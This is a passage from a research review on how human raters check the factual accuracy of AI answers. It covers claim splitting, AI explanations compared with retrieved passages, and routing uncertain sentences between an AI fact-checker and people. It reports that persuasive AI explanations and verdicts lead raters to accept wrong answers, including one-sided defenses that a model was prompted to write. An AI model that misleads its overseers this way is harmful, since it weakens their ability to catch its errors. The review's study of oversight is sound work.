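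Metropolitansky and Larson built a splitter, Claimify, to reduce such problems. It first removes content that can't be verified, then resolves ambiguous wording, and then extracts claims. If the surrounding text doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify skips the whole sentence. This avoids checking a claim that the answer never made, but it also leaves any clear facts in that sentence unchecked.

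One test for lost context is to check each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. Even with Claimify, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of claims when the evidence came from Google. Each version had its own search, so some of these differences may come from the search results.

They also compared Claimify with three other splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot:

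| Splitter | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

GPT-4o ran all the splitters and also graded their claims, though the researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with its grades. About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer, so a rater could count an error that the answer doesn't contain. VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable details, and raters who see only the extracted claims can't catch errors in the missing details. If splitting keeps 88% of the false details and raters catch 70% of those, they catch about 62% of the errors in the answer.

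An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen. The biography still has high precision, because precision counts only the claims an answer makes. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that experts list in advance what a good answer must include and what it should avoid. A model then looks for those points in each answer. Dietz has built a prototype but reports no measured gain in accuracy.

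Splitting can also lose the links between facts. In the sentence "Littering fell by half because the town banned plastic bags," the ban and the fall may both be real, even if littering began to fall two years before the ban. Splitting the sentence into those two facts removes the false part, the word "because". Hu and colleagues list missing causal and comparative links as typical splitting errors, and the splitter that Niwa and colleagues used has a separate step to restore them. That step can't help when two true facts placed side by side lead the reader to a false conclusion, because no sentence states the conclusion.

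Weighting all claims equally can also hide an error about what the user asked. Only a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' data directly answered the question, and most of the rest were background. One answer wrongly said that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, then correctly gave the number to dial. An answer with one such error and nine true asides still has a precision of 90%.

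Outright mistakes in splitting seem less common. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual check of 410 claims found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that needed more context. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, and correcting them hardly changed the overall scores. Splitting too little also causes some errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes cases where an automatic checker accepted a claim with several parts because the evidence supported one of them.

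Faithful splits can still differ from one another. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared human splitting with ChatGPT's and found that the number of claims differed for 66 of 277 sentences. For *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), researchers rewrote their guidelines several times, yet agreement on the facts in German administrative documents remained highly variable, even between two people. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about California's plastic bag ban also implies that California exists. If a splitter added "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Marie Curie died" to the five claims above, precision would rise from 80% to 86% with no change to the answer.

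### Labelling whole sentences instead

Some recent studies therefore label whole sentences. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked experts to judge sentences as written in long research reports, with the full report as context. If any part of a sentence was contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence received that label. They chose this rule to avoid noise from imperfect splitting and to keep the labels usable for future checkers. If the labels were attached to extracted claims instead, a better splitter might produce a new list in which some of the labeled claims had no counterpart.

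Jain and colleagues also used sentences, but they were choosing between sentences and whole answers, and they found good reference labels easier to collect for sentences. Their AI fact-checker still split each sentence into claims before searching for evidence. Raters can also split a sentence into claims and use them as a checklist while recording a verdict on the sentence.

Under the strict rule, one false alarm is enough to reject a whole sentence. A rater who wrongly flags 5% of true claims would reject about a fifth of error-free sentences with 4.4 claims each, if the mistakes are independent. A sentence label also doesn't show where the error is. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark the wrong words in every refuted claim, and this would work equally well for sentences.

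## Retrieved passages compared with AI explanations

Raters have to compare an answer with a source, whether they judge whole sentences or single claims. Software can find the relevant text and leave the verdict to the rater, or an AI model can give its own verdict on the answer and explain why.

Suppose a rater is checking the false claim that Marie Curie died in Paris. A search program might find the paragraph of a biography that describes her death in a sanatorium in the Alps, and the rater would notice the conflict. A model might instead write that the claim is false and mention the sanatorium, which takes less time to read. But it might also write that the claim is true because Curie lived and worked in Paris for most of her life, and a rater who sees only that explanation has nothing to check it against.

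### Ten paragraphs or one explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal et al., 2023) was the first systematic comparison of retrieved passages and AI explanations. In the study, 80 people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of statements that players of a game wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool each other. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

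There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked out by a search program. The third saw the claim with an explanation that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote using the same ten paragraphs. The fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the ten paragraphs and the single explanation.

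| What raters saw | Accuracy, all claims | Where the single explanation was right | Where it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| One explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The 69% and 77% are weighted averages of the two columns beside them. GPT-3.5's verdict was right on 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations would have been right slightly more often if they had copied every verdict.

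People seemed about equally accurate overall with retrieved passages and with explanations, and explanations took less than half the time. But on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, which was worse than people with no help and is over-reliance in the strict sense. People who read the passages did slightly better than those with no help, but each person saw only four or five of these claims, so that difference means little. The 35% is also not the rate at which people detected false claims, because some of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calling a true claim false.

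Si and colleagues found that when raters recognized that an explanation was wrong, they relied on contradictions within it 41% of the time. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

Showing raters explanations both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but also made the AI less useful when it was right. Most often, raters picked the more convincing side, and GPT-3.5 could invent support for either. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting explanation gave his rank as third and the opposing one as fifth, and a rater can't tell which to believe without a source.

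Combining the paragraphs with an explanation didn't significantly improve on the paragraphs alone. People shown both evidently read both, since they took the longest, but they did worse than the paragraph group on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. With groups this small, that difference could be due to chance.

### The whole article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran a comparison with twice as many people and added a third option, the full source document. They took three articles about threatened animals from The Conversation, where academics write for the general public. An open-weight OpenAI model extracted five answers from each: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

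All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers had the same model write a plausible but wrong version of each and showed participants wrong versions about 30% of the time. One article reported that feeding predators had cut their raids on capercaillie nests from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version, feeding raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%.

The 162 participants, all from Prolific, marked each answer correct or incorrect. A third had a searchable PDF of the full article. Another third had the three paragraphs that shared the most vocabulary with the answer, and the rest had an AI explanation. The last two groups could not open the article.

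| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per judgment (correct judgments only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = .08). Judging by accuracy and speed alone, a developer would choose the explanations.

The acceptance figures tell a different story, and together with accuracy they allow a rough calculation of how many errors each group caught. Accuracy follows the earlier formula, where *p* is the share of false answers, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Acceptance counts the false answers that raters miss and the true ones that they pass:

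accuracy = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*)

acceptance = *p* × (1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *F*:

accuracy − acceptance = *p* × (2*D* − 1), so *D* = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 2*p*.

With *p* = 0.30, the explanation group's detection rate, *D*, is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%. Substituting *D* into either line gives *F*.

| Derived figures | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
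|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| False answers missed, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| True answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

These figures are approximate, because the 30% is an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If the true share were 28% or 32%, the detection rates would change by about two points at most. Irons and colleagues tested the judgments of false answers directly and found that the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups. They report no significant difference between the passage group and the full-article group.

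The explanation group missed two or three times as many errors as the others, but it rarely rejected a true answer, which made up for most of the lost accuracy. This would help even more if fewer answers were false. If only 5% were false and the rates stayed the same, the explanation group would be the most accurate at 95%, followed by the article group at 90% and the passage group at 84%, though the explanation group would still miss three errors in five.

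If the published times held for all judgments, a rater would catch about 17 errors an hour with the full article, 26 with the passages and 17 with the explanations. Raters worked faster with explanations than with the full article, but by this estimate they caught no more errors per hour.

Irons and colleagues connect this result to older research on automation. Machines that gather information usually help people, but those that also recommend a decision can make people disengage from the task and notice fewer of the machine's mistakes. Participants who saw explanations trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group. They didn't trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

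Ordinary explanations would probably do less harm than those that produced the 41% figure. The researchers had asked the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to treat a one-sided defense as an independent check. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong despite its instructions, and the researchers kept those explanations, so the AI may have pointed out some of the errors that people caught. In the earlier experiment, GPT-3.5 was asked a neutral question, and raters still followed it when it was wrong.

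The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the data. Professional raters who know the material may be harder to persuade. A model generated the errors on request, and some were glaring, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. Such errors are easy to catch from a single paragraph, so the results may overstate how useful the passages are.

### Answers that draw on several parts of a text

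Passages worked less well for longer answers. Irons and colleagues compared simple answers (place and technology) with answers that combined several points (threats, findings and recommendations). All three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers. On combined answers, the article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It also scored higher than the passage group, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .08).

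The search method probably explains part of this. It ranked each paragraph by the words it shared with the answer, giving more weight to rare words, and showed the top three. If an article mentions four threats to an animal in four separate paragraphs, three paragraphs can't confirm them all. The rater has to guess whether the fourth threat is missing from the article or only from the paragraphs shown. Participants with passages accepted fewer of the combined answers than those with the full article. Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected answers they couldn't fully check, which would also fit the high false alarm rate.

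Even when Si and colleagues retrieved ten paragraphs for each claim, the paragraphs contained all the sentences needed to check it for only 81.5% of claims, and at least one of them for 93%. Raters were less accurate when evidence was missing, and so was GPT-3.5, whose verdicts were right 80% of the time with complete evidence and 68% of the time without it. An explanation based on incomplete passages has the same gaps, but raters can no longer see them.

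*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking all the available sentences instead of choosing a fixed set. The sentences needed to check a claim should come early, and people read until they have seen enough. For example, checking the claim that the album *Telos* is by a band from New York City takes two sentences, one naming the band, Forevermore, and another placing its origin in Indianapolis. In a user study, people read fewer sentences and judged claims more accurately with the ranking than with a fixed selection. Giving raters a few passages and a link to the full document would be a cruder way to let them read only as much as they need.

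### Sources that people don't open

Retrieved passages help only people who read them. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Some saw Google's top three results beside each answer, some ran the search themselves, and some had neither.

Ratings of answers with serious errors averaged 3.01 without search results, 2.65 with ready-made results and 2.63 when people searched for themselves. Ratings of answers with minor errors fell from 3.66 to 3.37 with ready-made results and 3.42 with people's own searches, both still above the middle of the scale. Only people who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher. About nine in ten results contained a correct answer in both search groups, so better results don't explain that difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI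 system presents evidence for its own answer.

Links are a weaker form of help than text on the screen. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered yes-or-no and either-or questions after reading an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether it came with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both:

| Added to the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
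|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which partly explains the low scores in the last column. The differences between rows are more informative. Links alone helped people resist wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time when they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any.

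Page layout seems to matter a great deal for whether people check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents behind buttons in the same window as an AI's verdict on a claim. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Explanations made people less thorough. When participants saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55–57% when they also had an explanation.

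Even so, explanations did not make people significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. People accepted 39.5% of wrong verdicts when the AI justified its verdict, 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty and 35.5% when it explained nothing. This is the best evidence that explanations do less harm when the source is one click away. But every group saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show how people would have done with the documents alone. It also encouraged caution, because the alternative to accepting a verdict was to "do more research", which had no penalty.

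Citations can make an answer more convincing even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers. Citations raised people's trust even when they were random, but people who checked them reported lower trust. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters on the public site Search Arena did not significantly penalize citations that contradicted the claims they were attached to. Raters do react to faults they can see without opening a source. Hou and colleagues analyzed a set of answers to research questions and found that people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

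Highlighting can help people check answers faster, but it can also make them more likely to accept wrong ones. In *HoT* (2025), a model solved arithmetic and reading problems and highlighted the facts it had used from the question. Sixty-three students then judged whether solutions were correct, some with the highlights and some without. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students accepted more of the correct solutions (84.5%, up from 78.8%) but caught fewer of the incorrect ones (54.8%, down from 72.2%).

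Highlights direct attention to what the model marked as relevant, which makes any fact the model missed easier for readers to miss too. *HoT* still estimates that highlights would improve raters' accuracy on real datasets, where most answers are correct. By its figures, this holds whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong, but raters would miss more errors than they would without highlights.

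### Better models, more convincing mistakes

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a newer model would give fewer wrong explanations, but raters wouldn't necessarily catch more of the ones that remain. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's reasoning helps readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a small trial, 19 students judged answers to competition math problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning.

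For a larger comparison, Zhu and colleagues used AI raters, whose judgments agreed moderately with the students'. Across seven models, reasoning from the more accurate ones tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the difference came mainly from their wrong answers. Training on human preferences had a similar effect in one small model. Of the wrong answers to grade-school math problems that AI raters had at first accepted, they rejected 72% after reading reasoning the model wrote before this training, but only 60% after reading reasoning it wrote afterward.

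Rewriting the reasoning with information from an outside fact-check helped the AI raters catch more errors on factual questions. Rewording the reasoning didn't help, and neither did making its tone match the model's real confidence.

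## Dividing the checking between raters and an AI fact-checker

In the experiments on passages and explanations, a person judged every answer. A developer could instead accept an AI fact-checker's verdict wherever it is usually right and ask people only about the other sentences. Many researchers call this routing. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call it hybridization and distinguish it from rater assistance, which means giving people an AI tool. A developer can do both by assisting the people who judge the remaining sentences.

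Jain and colleagues tried the combination in the DeepMind study that also tested bonuses. Their 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Bard chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Each sentence's reference label was the majority verdict of the three trained fact-checkers. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought contained nothing to check.

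Bridgers described the design as a sandwich in *Scalable Oversight* (2024), a talk given before the results were in. The AI is better at fact-checking than ordinary raters but worse than trained fact-checkers, so the researchers could measure whether ordinary raters and the AI together came closer to the trained fact-checkers than either did alone.

### Where the checker's confidence comes from

The AI fact-checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps. For a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, they would go roughly like this:

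1. Split the sentence into claims: strawberries contain vitamin C, and the amount is a large part of what a person needs in a day.
2. Search the web, repeatedly if necessary, for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Pick out the most relevant quotations, for example that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
4. Explain, claim by claim, what the quotations imply.
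5. Give an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is accurate.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence. Some runs broke the required format, which left an average of about 33 usable runs per sentence. The most common result among these became the verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 30 of 33 runs returned "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 91%. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the score could not fall below 50%.

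A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the verdicts are right. Of all the verdicts with a confidence of 70%, for example, 70% should be correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort the verdicts into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

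A perfect score is 0. Jain and colleagues describe their checker as fairly well calibrated, and its least certain verdicts fit that description. It was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

### Sending 280 sentences to people

The researchers sent those 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. With 33 usable runs, a sentence went to people if the runs split 20 to 13 or more evenly. The researchers kept the AI's verdict for every other sentence.

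The accuracy of the combined system is a weighted average:

accuracy = (share the AI keeps) × (AI's accuracy there) + (share sent to people) × (people's accuracy there).

The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, so it made about 236 errors. About 111 were in the 280 uncertain sentences and about 125 were in the other 1,638, where its accuracy was therefore 92.4%. The majority vote of people without AI help was right on 71.3% of the uncertain sentences. Using their votes for the uncertain sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest gives a combined accuracy of 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% = 89.3%.

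| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% | 236 |
| People without AI help | 71.3% | 89.3% | 206 |
| People with search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% | 169 |
| Imaginary people who are never wrong | 100% | 93.5% | 125 |

The error counts are calculated from the rounded percentages, so they could be off by two or three.

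People who judged all 1,918 sentences on their own scored 80.6% by majority vote, well below the AI. Routing scored higher than either because people did better than the AI on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low.

In the best result, about 125 of the 169 remaining errors were in sentences that no person looked at. For these sentences, most of the AI checker's runs agreed on the wrong verdict. Better raters or better tools for raters can't remove these errors, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

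Sending more sentences to people would not have solved the problem. Judging by the published majority scores, people were right on between 82% and 87% of the sentences the AI kept, while the AI was right on 92.4%. If people had judged all of those sentences, they would have corrected some of the AI's 125 errors but made at least 213 of their own.

Accepting a false sentence and rejecting a true one both count as errors here, so the 125 errors are not a count of missed false sentences. For the same reason, the accuracy scores alone don't show what share of false sentences the AI or the raters caught.

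Routing saves a lot of human work. In the run with search results and quotations, raters produced 14.8 ratings per paid hour. At that speed, rating 280 sentences five times each takes about 95 hours, compared with about 650 hours for all 1,918. With those 95 hours of rating, the system made 67 fewer errors than the AI alone, or one fewer for about every 85 minutes of paid work. At the $16 an hour that GlobalLogic paid its general raters, removing each error would cost about $23, before overheads and the cost of running the AI 50 times per sentence.

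### What to show the people who get the hard sentences

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help works best on the uncertain sentences by dividing raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no AI help. A second saw the checker's search results, and a third also saw the quotations the checker had picked out. Six groups saw various combinations of the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw a "debate", two complete fact-checks of the same sentence that argued for opposite verdicts.

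All the groups could search the web themselves. Those with AI help also read several warnings that it could be misleading.

These are the average scores of individual raters on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
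| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from other published results.

Only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. Reasoning and verdicts together raised it far more when the AI was right, but lowered it so much when the AI was wrong that the overall gain was small and not significant. Unlike a bare verdict, a verdict with a confidence score caused significant over-reliance, even though the score on these sentences was always low.

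It's easier to see what each kind of help does by counting sentences. When a developer replaces the AI's verdicts with a person's, the person corrects some of the AI's errors and overturns some of its correct verdicts. Here is what one average rater would do with the 280 sentences, of which the AI had about 111 wrong and 169 right:

| What the rater saw | AI errors corrected | Correct AI verdicts overturned | Net gain |
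|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 68 | 49 | 19 |
| Search results and quotations | 71 | 35 | 36 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Nearly all of the improvement from the quotations came from raters overturning fewer of the AI's correct verdicts. That is useful, but the quotations hardly helped raters correct the AI's errors. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts prevented even more mistaken overturns, but it also led them to leave 18 AI errors in place that an unassisted rater would have corrected.

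The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the first table held for other sentences, reasoning and verdicts would beat quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, though, a developer would do better still to accept the AI's verdict without asking any raters, so showing them the verdict would be the best choice only in the narrow range between. These exact limits mean little, because the rates would surely change on easier sentences and a majority vote would shift the numbers. But routing still gives people the sentences on which the AI's conclusions are least reliable, and those are the worst sentences on which to show its conclusions.

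The debate group did no better than the group without help, and significantly worse than the group with quotations. The two opposing fact-checks prevented over-reliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored them. The debate put twice as much text on the screen as the next-longest kind of help, and the researchers had never trained the model to argue for both sides.

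None of the help saved time. Raters took longer with every kind than without any, and longest with the search results alone.

### Practiced raters

In the later wave of practiced raters, those without AI help scored 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences. This was slightly higher than raters with quotations had scored earlier, and quotations no longer helped. Raters who saw all of the AI help, including the verdicts and the confidence score, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those without it (p = .004).

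Perhaps practiced raters had learned to find the same evidence themselves, so the quotations gave them nothing new. The AI's wrong verdicts could still mislead them.

Routing the uncertain sentences to raters still improved on the AI alone, which scored 87.7%. The combined system scored 90.3% when practiced, unassisted raters decided those sentences by majority vote. It scored 90.5% when the raters had quotations, a difference of about four sentences from the unassisted result, and 88.9% when they had everything on the screen.

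### How much of the gain is real

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff because it gave the best result on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report that result. Any cutoff chosen this way will look somewhat better than it would on new sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. The later wave is somewhat reassuring, because the best cutoffs with new ratings were again between 62% and 72%. However, it reused the sentences and the AI's verdicts, so any luck in the checker's confidence scores for those sentences would have carried over.

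The 91.3% figure is less reliable than the 89.3%. To get enough votes per sentence, the researchers let everyone who had taken part before join the run that included quotations. They then compared its result with the votes of unassisted raters from the first wave, who had less practice. Some of the improvement from 71.3% to 84.5% on the uncertain sentences must therefore be due to experience rather than the quotations.

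The ten-group experiment was a fairer comparison, because the groups worked at the same time and had no members in common. In that experiment, quotations added six percentage points on the 280 sentences, which is 17 sentences, or 0.9 points on the whole set. If majorities gain about as much as individuals, the quotations explain a little under half of the two-point rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. In the later wave, quotations added 0.2 points.

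Even the six-point gain could partly be luck. Its p-value is .023, but the researchers compared each of nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them worked and the nine tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. The benefit was also smaller and not significant when raters could earn a bonus. The harm from showing reasoning together with verdicts is much better established, with p-values below .001 both with and without the bonus.

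The models are also old. Bard's answers date from before March 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations behind. A newer checker would make fewer mistakes, but the value of routing depends on whether the checker's confidence score still identifies the remaining mistakes and whether people can still correct them.

### Routing with newer models

Jain has since led two studies that tested routing on a wider range of tasks. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), paired volunteers from Prolific with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on tasks that included factual questions, long reading passages, graduate-level science and spotting deception. People mostly answered the questions themselves instead of judging a finished answer, so the results apply only indirectly to raters. The researchers did fix the earlier problem with the cutoff by setting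 it on 40% of the questions and testing it on the other 60%.

GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, people on 49.9%, and the best combination on 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and it comes from the best of several routing rules, which the researchers picked after seeing the test results. They estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the study can't show whether routing helped.

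A perfect router would have achieved a larger gain, scoring about 78%. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the confidence score didn't identify which ones.

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for routing. Suppose an AI is right on 88 of 100 sentences and gives each one a confidence of 88%. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a developer can't tell which 12 sentences to send to people. Routing requires wrong verdicts to get lower scores than right ones. AUC, which Steyvers and colleagues used for people's confidence, measures how well the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

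Xu and colleagues cut the calibration error of GPT-5-mini's stated confidence from 0.182 to 0.077 by rescaling it, but rescaling doesn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence. On the deception tasks, every confidence measure they tried had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

In summer 2026, Jain and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, founded a nonprofit called Sampura Research to continue this work. According to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), they had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. They want to build a judge that combines people and AI, which might, for instance, bring in a person when the AI is unsure. They also plan a public ranking to compare it with human-only and AI-only judges. The founders told Bloomberg they are open to the possibility that AI alone will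 work best.

The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), came out that October, with researchers from Sampura and several universities. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items and compared them with answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They chose tasks on which both people and models made many mistakes, so that routing could help. Overall, the majority vote of three people scored 62.5%, and Sonnet scored 65.3%.

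They describe the potential for routing with two quantities:

- the opportunity, Ω, is the share of items where people are right and the AI is wrong;
- the risk, *R*, is the share of items where people are wrong and the AI is right.

A router improves on the AI only if it picks more items from Ω than from *R*. A perfect router would pick all of Ω and none of *R*, so its accuracy would be the AI's accuracy plus Ω. For Sonnet, Ω was 12.7% and *R* was 15.5%, so a perfect router would have been 78.0% accurate.

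If people and Sonnet had made their mistakes independently, Ω would have been 62.5% × 34.7%, or about 21.7%. It was about nine points lower because some items are hard for both. Even so, pairing either model with people worked better than pairing the two models. Perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9% on the held-out items, compared with 78–79% for perfect routing between either model and people.

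Real routers captured very little of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and rater group. On average, routing scored 0.3 points lower than using only the people or only the AI, whichever was better on that task, even though the researchers chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. With all held-out items pooled, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people did improve the result, from 67.0% to 68.0%.

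The results for factual questions were more encouraging. Both studies used FACTS Search, a set of questions that usually require a web search:

| Model | AI alone | People alone | Best routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (Xu and colleagues) | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Shi and colleagues) | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Shi and colleagues) | 89.2% | 80.4% | 89.6% |

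Routing clearly helped Sonnet, which was about as accurate as the people, but routing added only three right answers out of 180 for GPT-5-mini and one out of 240 for Gemini. Sonnet and people together scored lower than Gemini alone, so a developer choosing between hiring raters and switching to a better model would have done better to switch models, at least on these questions.

Human raters are also the main expense. Rishub Jain reports in a funding proposal, *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, that the project behind the GPT-5-mini study spent 90% of its $18,000 budget on them.

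### Help that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

Both studies also gave people AI help, and the results resemble those of the DeepMind study. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. On the 20 of these questions that came from the FACTS Search test set, majorities of unassisted people got nine right, GPT-5-mini got six, and majorities of people who saw its two answers also got six. This is too few questions to be more than an illustration, but if the pattern held more widely, there would be no reason to ask people after showing them the AI's answers, because they would be no more accurate than the AI.

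Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing people three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order and hiding its confidence. People still corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors with this help than without it. On items Sonnet got wrong, majorities were right 20.6% of the time with help and 36.7% without it.

Splitting the task into smaller questions, with Gemini answering the ones it was confident about, had a similar effect. Majorities of raters corrected 36.2% of Gemini's errors without this help and 21.8% with it. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters had little left to do but review its answers.

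The worst result came from FACTS Search, where seeing three candidate answers lowered people's accuracy from 80.4% to 53.3%. Sonnet had written the candidates without web search, although it could search when it answered the questions on its own. People apparently chose among poor candidates instead of looking for the answer. This is evidence against showing people answers from a model that can't look things up, more than against AI help in general. Shi and colleagues have no record that they assigned people to the groups at random, so some of the differences may be due to who was in each group.

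The researchers also found two problems that could easily mislead anyone comparing assisted with unassisted raters. Initially, each FACTS Search question had about 7 ratings from the unassisted group but only about 3 from the assisted groups. More votes make a majority more accurate, so AI help looked worse than it was. On the cultural questions, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but almost none from the group given smaller questions, which made that kind of help look better than it was. The researchers corrected both mistakes before publishing. The DeepMind waves have a milder version of the first problem because the last wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which may partly explain the drop from 91.3% to 90.5%.

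### Errors the AI is sure about

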